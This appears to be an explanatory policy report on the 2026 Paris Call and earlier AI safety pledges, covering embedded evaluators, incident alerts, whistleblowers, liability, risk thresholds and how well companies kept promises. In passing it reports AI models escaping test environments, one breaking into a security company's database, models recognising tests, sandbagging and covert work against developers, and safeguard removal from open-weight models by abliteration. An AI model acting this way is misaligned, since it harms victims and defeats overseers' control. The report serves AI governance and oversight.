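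The network took its present name in December 2025, and the United Kingdom became its coordinator. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflected the network's "evolving priorities". MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) highlighted the loss of the word "safety", which the British and American institutes had dropped from their own names earlier that year. The new name describes a narrower job, since a scientist can measure what a model does without taking a view on whether anyone should release it. That probably makes it easier for governments with different views on regulation to stay in the network. It also suits the Call, whose signatories want the network to help with methods and do not ask it to judge particular models.

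In July 2026 the network completed its first good-practice guidance for third-party evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists the guidance's main subjects as choosing objectives and benchmarks, making results comparable, eliciting a model's abilities, and keeping proper logs. Members plan to turn next to models that act as agents, the kind involved in the incidents of 2026. The signatories can build on this guidance, but it covers how to test a model once evaluators have access to it, and no developer has to give them that access.

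Membership of the network and support for the Call overlap only partly. Of the six states that certainly signed on 9 November, Canada and France have their own institutes in the network, Finland and the Netherlands take part through the European Union, and Bahrain and Norway are not members. The United States did not sign the Call but belongs to the network, so American government evaluators can influence the common framework through it. China has neither signed the Call nor joined the network.

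### How outsiders tested models in 2025 and 2026

Government institutes and private groups have been testing frontier models for several years. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in August 2024 to let the US government's institute test their models before and after release. The UK's AI Security Institute has tested agents from OpenAI and at least one other developer. But most outside evaluators have worked through external interfaces shortly before a model's release, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in September 2026.

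Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of that kind could not have prevented the Hugging Face incident, because the model responsible was an unreleased research model. Apollo, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, gives two broader reasons for evaluators to start earlier and see more. First, some of the worst risks arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Second, many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on how the company responds when a monitor raises an alarm. Models also increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence than it used to be.

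Many evaluators now favour embedded evaluation, in which outsiders work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Several chief executives endorsed it in September 2026, and the AI Evaluator Forum's letter links to posts by the heads of Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Sam Altman pledged employee-level access on 12 September in response to a similar pledge from Anthropic. In the accord they signed at the White House later that month, companies also pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. OpenAI and Anthropic signed a weaker promise in Paris than their chief executives had made two months earlier. The Call had to suit ten companies, some with far less money and staff to devote to outside evaluators.

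GovAI's researchers recommend that embedded evaluators begin by examining how a company monitors the agents it uses internally, what security controls and permissions those agents have, and how well aligned the models are. The researchers want the work to be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every three months and a clear procedure for evaluators who find something alarming.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had started to receive "employee-like access" in October and would publish its risk assessments. METR had already reviewed several of the company's risk reports over the previous year. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face.

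Anthropic requires evaluators to hold no equity in the company and not to depend on it financially or operationally. This is close to the open letter's first condition, but its signatories would also exclude firms with other significant business with the developer. Whether a consulting firm like Accenture would pass depends on how much other work it does with Anthropic. Hugging Face would be an unusual evaluator because it signed the Call as a developer, but it gained firsthand experience this summer of what an escaped agent can do.

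OpenAI followed on 16 November, a week after signing the Call. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside groups:

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run and the agreed access |
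| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and the gaming of rewards | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers; publishes some findings |

Evaluators can see some of the material that OpenAI's own researchers use, including unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems. They can also talk to the staff responsible. This access is far greater than a public interface offers, and it covers training and internal use, where the problems of 2026 began.

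The four groups differ in how independent they are. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises its assessment to the public as well as to the company. Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its part looks much like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. The refusal is evidence of Goodfire's independence, but OpenAI's reported interest in buying it means that OpenAI is not an ordinary client.

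In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research treats its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of its agreement with OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may then tell readers how the redaction affects its conclusions.

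A stricter rule applies to conversations with staff. If an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Hiding bad news would therefore have some downside for OpenAI, though readers might never find out what the news was.

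Critics mainly objected that these terms fell short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) called the pilot "much more restrictive" than the employee-level access he had offered. Mowshowitz reached the same conclusion, though he praised the choice of evaluators and thought the pilot plausibly satisfied the White House accord. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

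The pilot is also short. Apollo's four months and Transluce's six weeks fall far short of the continuous evaluation that GovAI recommends, and METR's first assessment covers a single training run. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before the pilot began, warned that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on a company's decisions. OpenAI has given its evaluators a good deal of access, but it has not yet received a finding that would delay a model. The Paris Call does not oblige it to act on such a finding, or to renew any of the four arrangements when they end.

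## What else does the Paris Call add, and what does it leave out?

The Paris Call also covers who is told when something goes wrong, who may speak up about it, and who pays. It is the only one of the four texts in which signatories name the danger of people removing safeguards from open-weight models. The signatories promised much more on some subjects than on others.

| Subject | Nearest forerunner in the three earlier texts | What the Paris signatories did |
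|---|---|---|
| Alerts about incidents | White House promise to share information about safety risks | All **commit** to sharing and early warning in general, but only **recognise** the value of common categories and timely reports |
| Whistleblowers | None; the White House text has rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses | Governments **commit** to confidential channels |
| Protection of companies' own researchers | Seoul promise of internal governance | Developers **recognise** its importance |
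| Responsibility for large-scale damage | None | Governments **recognise** a need for clear laws |
| Removal of safeguards | White House promise to share information about attempts to get round them | Developers **acknowledge** the risk |

### Alerts about incidents

The 2023 promise to share information mostly covered what a company learns about its models, such as a new dangerous ability. When a model has broken into somebody's computers, the victim and other developers may need to know within hours. The G7's Hiroshima code of October 2023 came closer to meeting this need because it called for developers to work towards reporting incidents to one another and to governments.

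The Paris signatories went into more detail about incidents. They want companies and governments to classify incidents in the same way, and they include "material precursor signals of serious harm", which would cover a model that tried to leave its test environment and failed. The category "AI control incidents" is also new in these texts, but the Call doesn't define it.

A warning system depends on companies classifying incidents in the same way. If an AI agent logs into a system it had no reason to touch, then stops on its own, one company may record a security breach, another a faulty test setup, and a third nothing at all. A government that adds up their reports learns very little. Work on common definitions had begun before the Call. *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), by the AI policy non-profit The Future Society, mentions an expert workshop on AI incidents that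 the group helped to run with the OECD in November 2025.

Faster sharing might have helped with the break-ins of 2026. Google's case happened in May, but Anthropic, which used the same testing contractor, Irregular, did not review its own records until late July. If Google or Irregular understood in May what had happened, they could have warned the contractor's other customers, and Anthropic and Meta could have checked their test environments about two months earlier.

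In the text from the Government of the Netherlands, rapid alert systems are to build on existing arrangements, including those for cybersecurity. That is a sensible place to start, because security teams already exchange warnings across borders. But a typical cybersecurity warning describes a software flaw and a fix that recipients can apply themselves. If the problem is a model's behaviour, its developer may be the only one able to retrain it, and everyone else can do little more than restrict what it can access.

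Companies also have reasons not to report. A report can embarrass them, help a competitor or give a victim's lawyers evidence. The signatories offered no legal protection to companies that report promptly, set no deadline and named no recipient. Since information may pass "between AI companies", a developer that told one competitor and no government could argue that it had shared the information.

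### Whistleblowers

In Paris, governments treated employees as a source of warnings, whereas none of the three earlier texts mentions whistleblowers. The White House commitments offered rewards to outsiders who found weaknesses, but their passage on protecting model weights treated employees as a possible threat.

Employees can know about things that outsiders cannot, such as unreleased models, skipped tests and unanswered alarms. Most of what the public knows about the incidents of 2026 comes from companies that chose to disclose them.

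The governments commit to a secure channel and freedom from retaliation. The channel is much easier to provide, since a ministry can set one up in a few weeks. A government that wants to protect an engineer from being fired, or from being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement, needs a law that overrides her contract and a court or agency that will apply it.

The promise to protect employees who report also depends on jurisdiction. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American companies, and the United States did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco could write to a French channel, but France could not stop her employer from dismissing her under American law. The promise better protects staff at Mistral AI in France or Cohere in Canada, where the government that receives the report also controls employment law.

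Companies could have closed much of this gap by promising not to dismiss or sue employees who raise safety concerns with a government, since companies are the ones who might retaliate. Instead, developers only recognised the importance of "transparent reporting lines that protect internal researchers". A reporting line lets a researcher take a concern to someone with the power to act, such as a board committee, without going through the manager whose deadline is at stake. At Seoul, companies promised clear roles and enough resources for safety but did not mention protecting the people who do the work. The Paris Call improves on this by raising the subject, but its wording on reporting lines does not oblige any company to change anything.

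The channels are for concerns about "systemic risks", another undefined term. An engineer would have a good case for using one to report that a shutdown mechanism failed its test, but perhaps not to report that a model discriminates against some job applicants.

### Who pays for the damage?

The earlier texts do not address legal liability. One of the Seoul outcomes is titled "Accountability", but it concerns who inside a company is responsible for safety and does not cover the company's liability to outsiders whose computers its model has damaged.

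Anthropic's Mythos 5 case, in which a model broke into a security company's database, shows why governments might want clearer rules. Anthropic trained and ran the model, but Irregular built the faulty test environment. Rules on defective products may not apply, because the damage happened during a test, with no customer or sale. The victim in such a case could also be in a different country from both companies.

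Jahangir (2026) reports in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that incidents involving AI agents have intensified the European debate on responsibility, including responsibility for harm during testing and before a product reaches the market. One of her guests, the Italian member of the European Parliament Brando Benifei, discussed the gaps left when a proposed AI Liability Directive was withdrawn and how hard it is to divide responsibility among the many companies involved in an AI product.

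In the Paris Call, governments recognise that laws should make responsibility clear, but only for "large-scale damages", which probably excludes the break-ins of 2026. The wording also allows nearly opposite laws. A government could make developers pay for all serious harm, whether or not they were careless, and require them to insure against it, or it could cap what they owe. Either law would be clear and would give companies the "legal certainty" that the clause mentions as a goal.

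Liability affects behaviour before any harm occurs, because a company that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them. Earlier, the Call says that "clear incentives can be used" to encourage companies to put safety and security first from the design phase onwards, but nobody promises to create them.

### Safeguards that anyone can remove

If a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with the right skills can undo the training that makes the model refuse requests for help with a weapon, even if that training took months. The Call names only one way to do this, abliteration.

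The earlier texts barely addressed this problem. The White House promise to protect model weights covered only unreleased ones. The 2025 Paris declaration lists "open" first among the qualities governments wanted AI to have, without mentioning any risk of openness alongside it. The Seoul companies promised to consider foreseeable misuse when they assess a model. This could be read to mean that a company about to publish a model's weights must already take the removal of safeguards into account, but the Seoul text does not say so explicitly.

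In Paris, developers acknowledged the risk and the importance of addressing it "while preserving the benefits of open-weight development for research, innovation and safety purposes". It is fair to cite safety as a benefit, since outside researchers can examine a model much more closely when they have its weights. The balance also suited the signatories that publish or host open-weight models.

Developers could have committed to testing each open-weight model with its refusals removed, because a determined criminal will use that version, and to withholding the weights if the results were too dangerous. The acknowledgement does not require such a test, but it may still have some use in an argument, since a developer that has signed it can hardly claim later that it did not foresee the removal of its safeguards.

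### How a risk threshold works

The Paris Call's largest omission is the risk threshold, a level of capability or risk, set in advance, beyond which a developer must add safeguards or stop. The Seoul commitments depend on such thresholds.

In an invented example, a developer worries that its models might help people make biological weapons. It asks volunteers without laboratory training to plan a harmless procedure that requires similar skills, and 10% of them succeed using a search engine. Before training its next model, the developer writes down two thresholds. If more than 20% of volunteers succeed with the model's help, the developer will run more thorough tests. If more than 30% succeed, it will not release the model without extra safeguards.

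A developer can go ahead with a model that brings the volunteers to 14%. At 23%, the developer has to examine the model more closely, because a short test may underestimate what a skilled user could get out of it. At 34%, the developer has to add safeguards, such as filters on the model's answers, and check that they work.

Choosing the figure early matters because once a company has spent heavily on training and announced a launch date, its managers will be tempted to decide that 34% is acceptable. A published threshold makes that harder to do quietly and lets outsiders compare a test result with a standard the company chose before it knew the result.

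Thresholds are less clear-cut in practice than in the example. Companies usually describe them in words, as OpenAI does with its "High" and "Critical" levels, so people can disagree about whether a model meets one. A threshold also covers only the dangers that someone thought to test for.

Nearly everything else in the Seoul commitments depended on thresholds, including the promise not to develop or deploy a model in the extreme case. Without a threshold, the procedure has tests and safeguards but nothing that connects them.

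The weakness at Seoul was that each company set its own threshold. If a competitor in the invented case had chosen 50%, it could have released the same model without extra safeguards, and both companies would have kept their word. The ministers at Seoul intended to develop proposals for shared thresholds before the summit in France. Under the company text, companies were already asked to align their thresholds with international agreements that their home governments had joined, which could include an agreement on shared thresholds.

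The 2025 Paris declaration contained no such proposals. In *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*, the AI policy publication Transformer complained that the summit was supposed to build on the Seoul promises but "ignored them entirely". In *'Devoid of any meaning'*, Davies (2025) interviewed experts at the summit who described it as a missed opportunity.

France had another chance to address thresholds in November 2026, but the word "threshold" does not appear in the Paris Call. The signatories set no shared limit and did not oblige companies to set their own. They promised to evaluate models and publish the non-sensitive findings. In the invented case, the 34% figure could therefore appear in the public repository, and the company could still release the model without extra safeguards and without breaking any promise in the Call.

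The signatories could still write thresholds into the common framework later, since it is supposed to cover risk management as well as evaluation. National authorities could also recognise a safety standard that contains thresholds, and the signatories have committed to comply strictly with recognised standards.

There were reasonable grounds for not agreeing on a shared figure in November. Results depend heavily on how evaluators run a test, and a figure that suits today's tests may be meaningless in a year. But these grounds do not explain why the signatories left out a weaker duty that would have required each frontier developer to publish its own thresholds and report when a model reaches one. Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had accepted most of that at Seoul, so repeating it would have added almost nothing to their commitments.

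### Promises from 2023 and 2025 that are missing

Several of the White House promises have no counterpart in the Paris Call, including the promise to secure model weights. This gap is surprising in a declaration with "security" in its title. The signatories worry about cyberattacks carried out with AI but do not promise to protect the models from theft. A developer's shutdown mechanism would not work on a stolen copy, so the omission weakens the Call's own promise about shutdown. The nearest wording is the sentence on incentives for safe and secure design.

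The Paris Call also omits the labelling of AI-made content. In the 2023 White House commitments, the companies promised watermarks or records of origin for audio and images. Labelling matters more to Black Forest Labs and Synthesia, whose products generate images and video, than to most signatories. Neither signed the White House or Seoul commitments, so neither has promised in any of these texts to label what its models produce.

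The third omission is research on social harms such as discrimination and threats to privacy, which the White House companies had agreed to treat as a priority. The harms the Paris signatories describe are large and physical or technical: weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and "cascading systemic risks". These categories would not cover a model that treats some loan applicants unfairly.

The older promises still apply to Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The other five companies in Paris made no earlier promises in these texts.

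The Call leaves out nearly all the priorities of the 2025 Paris declaration. On access, the signatories say only that they want AI to be "widely available to all" and evaluation methods to be accessible to countries in different regions. Those methods will be more useful to government laboratories than to people without reliable internet access. The Call contains nothing on jobs, working conditions, energy use, the environment or market concentration.

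A specialised declaration on severe risks, such as the Call, can reasonably leave out children and the climate. The 2025 declaration covered so many subjects that it said very little about each, and governments can deal with other harms elsewhere. The day after the Call, for example, the French presidency published a separate charter on safer AI for children, the *Charte d'engagement pour une intelligence artificielle plus sûre pour les enfants* (Élysée, 2026). The Call's omission of risk thresholds and the theft of model weights is much harder to justify, because both concern severe risks.

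### Red lines and the dispute over the Call

The French non-profit CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power. Stanciuc, who reported the criticism the day after the signing, also noted that the Call sets no shared risk limits.

The group had been campaigning for such limits for more than a year. It helped to organise the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which the journalist and Nobel laureate Maria Ressa announced at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. A red line here is a ban on building a certain kind of AI system, or on using AI in a certain way, whatever the safeguards. The appeal urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", and to hold all providers of advanced AI to shared thresholds. CeSIA (2025) argued in the accompanying press release that separate national efforts would not be enough to manage a technology that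 crosses borders.

The Paris Call, which OpenAI and Anthropic signed, contains no red lines. Fourteen months earlier, more than 200 people had signed a separate call for red lines on AI at its launch, including ten Nobel laureates and two former heads of state, according to Transformer's *Nobel laureates and AI developers call for ‘red lines’ on AI*. Senior employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the first signatories, but the chief executives of those companies were not. The number of prominent supporters later passed 300.

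The Paris Call falls far short of that appeal. Its signatories agreed on no prohibitions and no means of enforcement, seven weeks before the campaign's deadline. CeSIA had made a similar complaint about the New Delhi declaration in February, which arranged its aims under seven "chakras". The group titled its newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI").

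The complaint about weak enforcement applies equally to the other texts compared here. None of them includes a penalty, and Euronews' *AI executives sign accord to 'self-police' after White House meeting* (2026) described the American accord of September as only "morally binding". The signatories of the Paris Call could still have strengthened a voluntary declaration by setting a date for the common framework, naming a body to receive incident reports, or agreeing to publish a yearly list of what each had done.

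The complaint about shared limits is more specific, but it also raises a problem for the critics, because the 2025 appeal does not state what the red lines should be. When a reader objected in an online discussion that this was the central question, Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, CeSIA's director, replied that the exact wording "must emerge from a dedicated negotiation process". He thought naming even one line would probably have been fatal to the project, and the core team was unsure of the wording. If the supporters of red lines could not agree on one, ten AI companies and several governments would have struggled to do so in a single declaration.

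That defence of the Paris text is good but incomplete. Segerie argued that governments should negotiate the lines, and the Paris signatories could have promised to start that negotiation without knowing how it would end. Some candidate lines already existed. An earlier statement, which leading Chinese scientists also signed, called for bans on autonomous replication, power-seeking, autonomous cyberattacks and sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test.

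On the evening of the signing, President Macron argued for the Call, writing that AI was advancing very fast and brought real risks to collective security, so everyone had to act together. He spoke of safety "guaranteed by everyone's commitment". A critic would answer that a commitment cannot guarantee anything if breaking it has no consequences. The preamble, as published by the Élysée, more modestly describes the aim as laying "the necessary foundations for safe adoption".

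The civil society signatories' support carries more weight than the host's praise for his own event. The list from the Prime Minister of Canada includes Yoshua Bengio for LawZero, Henry Papadatos for SaferAI and Nicolas Miailhe for AI Safety Connect. Their signatures show that they support the text, but not necessarily that they think it is enough. Bengio also signed the appeal for red lines, which was presented at an AI Safety Connect event in New York.

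The two camps overlap, and both consider shared limits desirable, but they differ over whether a text without them is worth supporting. A supporter can argue that the Call puts OpenAI, Anthropic and several governments on record about loss of control and shutdown, and that its common framework offers a place to press for limits later. Publishing developers' results in one format would also give SaferAI, which assesses how companies manage risk, better material. The opposing worry is that governments will treat the signing as the achievement, and that pressure for anything stricter will fade.

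Another defence of the Call is that it did not have to repeat the Seoul commitments because it builds on them. The text gives some support for this. The signatories list the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid the groundwork, they want the new evaluation framework to build "on existing frameworks", and the Call does not cancel any Seoul promise.

The Paris Call's preamble mentions the Seoul commitments, but that does not extend them to companies that signed only the Paris Call. The five companies that signed both texts had already agreed to set risk thresholds. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Hugging Face, Sakana AI and Synthesia never agreed to do so. Some of them may never build a frontier model, in which case the gap matters little. If one does, it will have promised to be able to shut the model down, but not to decide beforehand what would make the model too dangerous to release.

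## Did companies keep their earlier promises?

The White House commitments are more than three years old and the Seoul commitments more than two, so researchers have had time to check whether companies kept them. Companies kept some well and others hardly at all, which gives some idea of how well they will keep the promises they made in Paris.

### Scoring the White House commitments

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough check, and it scores all sixteen signatories. The researchers split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, keeping to the wording of the text. For example, the promise to protect model weights became three questions, on cybersecurity, detecting insider threats, and limiting access to the staff who need it. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company,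 using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%.

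Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where they averaged 17% and eleven of the sixteen scored zero. The paper also gives 22.9% in one place, but the companies' individual scores fit the lower figure. Companies averaged 34% on the promise to reward outsiders who report weaknesses, and half scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared safety information with a government. All sixteen had published something about what their models can do, which also helps them market those models.

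The highest average was 92%, for watermarks and records of origin, but it was inflated because companies that make no audio or image models passed those questions automatically. Among the eight companies that do make them, the average was 84%.

A company with a low score may still have kept its promises. Only one of the eight promises, the one on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, so a company could protect its model weights well without disclosing how. Wang and colleagues accept this, but argue that companies that make public promises should show how they keep them. Their method can also be too generous, because a company passed if it had taken some constructive step, regardless of what else it did. For example, Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with child-protection groups, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child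 abuse.

The scores also don't show what companies would have done without the pledge. The six best performers were all members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They are also rich companies with large safety teams, and might have done most of what they were scored on anyway.

### Who published a safety framework?

The Seoul commitments are easier to check because each company had to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit of February 2025. In September 2024, four companies had one, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). By March 2025, METR (2025) counted twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. All twelve were among the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments by then, so 60% of signatories met the deadline or came close, although xAI had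 published only a draft.

The other eight were 01.ai, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) still counted eight missing frameworks that November, including those of all three Chinese signatories. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names only six companies that failed to publish. It leaves out IBM and Samsung, although the researchers had no framework from either to grade.

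The total has probably not risen since. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI from early 2026, again put it at twelve. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine leading developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu.ai (now Z.ai) had still published nothing, 17 months after the deadline.

Mistral is the only one of the eight that later signed the Paris Call. It has also signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give a framework to the EU's AI Office, so it may have written one that the public has not seen. An unpublished framework would still fall short of its Seoul promise to publish one.

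### What the frameworks contain

A company could meet the Seoul deadline with a poor document. Stelling and colleagues, working at SaferAI, one of the Paris Call's civil society signatories, graded all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria. The criteria came from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Firm wording such as "we will" scored higher than tentative wording such as "we may consider".

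The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. The researchers acknowledge that this was a very demanding standard for a young industry. But they also calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore concerns things that at least one competitor has already agreed to do.

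The frameworks were strongest at explaining how the company decides whether to go ahead with a model, with ten of the twelve scoring at least 50%. They were much weaker on oversight of that decision. Eight scored zero for having an executive in charge of risk, and seven scored zero for internal audits. No company reached 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate.

Measures against loss of control were also badly underdeveloped, and companies tended to describe research they hoped to do. Cohere left autonomy and self-replication out of its framework, arguing that studies of these dangers were not yet mature enough. The Paris Call, which Cohere signed, includes a sentence about a danger that Cohere's framework still excludes, unless the company has revised it since.

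These grades measure what a company has written down, so a company would score well even if it ignored its excellent framework, and badly if it worked carefully but documented little. The researchers disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third.

### Late and missing reports

Some of the sharpest disputes have been about reports on individual models. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 as an "experimental" model. About three weeks later, it published the model card, a short document on the model's abilities, limits and safety tests. In an open letter that August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its international promises. Google said it was keeping them.

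The White House commitments call for companies to publish a report for each significant new public release, but they set no deadline and do not define a release, so the wording allows both positions. A critic can say that a model millions of people can use has been released, and that a safety report is most useful before they start using it. Google could answer that an experimental version is a stage of testing and that it did publish the report.

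xAI's conduct is harder to defend. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although it had committed to sharing evaluation results, as Stelling and colleagues point out. The draft of xAI's framework had also contained specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the ones for cyberattack, and the final framework, published a month after the model, no longer contained them.

Anthropic reported some lapses of its own in October 2024. Its policy required evaluations every three months, and it finished one round three days late. Other tests had not used basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In the public log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) judges that these lapses posed minimal risk. The three-day delay hardly matters, but anyone can recognise it as a lapse because the policy set a specific interval. The company responded by extending that interval to six months.

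### The promise to pause

Most frameworks consist largely of what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls "if-then commitments", which require a company to take certain steps if a model reaches a certain capability. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy described the safeguards Anthropic would need at each level of capability. It was presented as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protection, which meant that Anthropic would pause if its safeguards were not ready.

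On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped that promise. Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons in its announcement:

- It had found thresholds much more ambiguous than expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high either. Slower laboratory trials were also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time they ended.
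- Governments had moved slowly, and the political mood had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- One company might be unable to meet the highest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND has described security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model, and considers it "currently not possible".

The underlying argument was that if Anthropic stopped and others did not, less careful companies would take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research on the strongest models. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, since doing so could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause.

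The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. It keeps the existing safeguards and adds a public list of explicitly nonbinding safety goals, along with a report every three to six months on the risks of the company's models, including some used only internally. Anthropic has revised the policy several times since. The April version states that the company remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, and another update that month let the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, ask for outside review of the risk reports. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July.

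Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word, and that some concluded no safety commitment from an AI laboratory was worth anything. Williams and Freund argue more specifically that without the promise, Anthropic is more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They say a pause would have shown the world that the company thought the danger serious, and that a report admitting the danger while justifying the release will not have the same effect. They add that competitors may copy the retreat without copying the new reports, and that Anthropic still sets its own goals, grades its own progress and mostly decides what to redact.

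Williams and Freund nonetheless came to view the change more favourably. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and the old promise had an escape clause. In the 2023 version, the company could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. From the second version on, it could consider lowering its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund would rather a company state honestly what it will do than make a promise it would not keep. That is reasonable, but it is also a severe criticism of the original policy, which Anthropic had let people treat as binding for more than two years.

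The revision is also hard to reconcile with Anthropic's Seoul promise to abandon a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below the company's thresholds. Anthropic could reply that it changed its approach openly and gave reasons, as the Seoul text allows. But the strongest promise in the text was never very strong if a company can cancel it by openly explaining why.

The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned their promises to pause, in OpenAI's case by leaving room to adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently. One reviewer thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". If each company may relax its requirements when another does, a single careless developer can lower the standard for all of them.

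Companies can be more or less cautious than their policies suggest. Nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, for example, Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks.

### Where companies stood in mid-2026

The July 2026 AI Safety Index is the newest broad comparison. Staff at the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, from risk assessment to whistleblowing. They used public documents up to 3 June and a questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered. Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas that expert knew, and the institute averaged their grades.

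Anthropic came first with a C+. OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, though OpenAI was just short of a C+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. No company scored above a D+ on plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

The grades reflect military work and lawsuits over users' suicides as well as broken promises, and they depend on the judgement of a small panel, some of whose members have long argued for strict controls on AI. The evidence predates the summer's disclosures and everything companies did in response, including OpenAI's halt system and the new arrangements for outside evaluators.

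The three sets of results in the table measure different things, so a company's scores should be compared with those of other companies in the same column.

| Company | White House promises, end of 2024 | Safety framework, 2025 | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Signed the Paris Call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C | Yes |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ | Yes |
| Microsoft | 73% | 18% | Not graded | Yes |
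| Cohere | 43% | 8% | Not graded | Yes |
| Mistral AI | Did not sign | None published | F | Yes |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C | No |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | D+ | No |
| Amazon | 67% | 18% | Not graded | No |
| xAI | Did not sign | 16% | F | No |

The two companies with the best records and two of those with the worst signed the Paris Call, so signing it is little indication of how reliable a company is.

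### What went with keeping a promise

Setting a deadline seems to have helped. The number of frameworks tripled in the six months around the Paris summit, and more than half of those in existence by late 2025 were published that year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). But companies that missed the deadline faced no consequences, and there is no sign that any of them has published a framework since.

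Companies also kept promises more often when outsiders could see the result. Anyone can see whether a framework or a model card exists, and the arguments over Gemini and Grok began because people noticed that something was missing. Outsiders cannot see how well a company guards its model weights, and most companies disclosed nothing about that promise. Visibility was not enough by itself, though. Companies most readily published what also helped them sell their products, and half the White House signatories could not show that they had a bounty programme covering their AI systems, even though such a programme is as visible as a model card.

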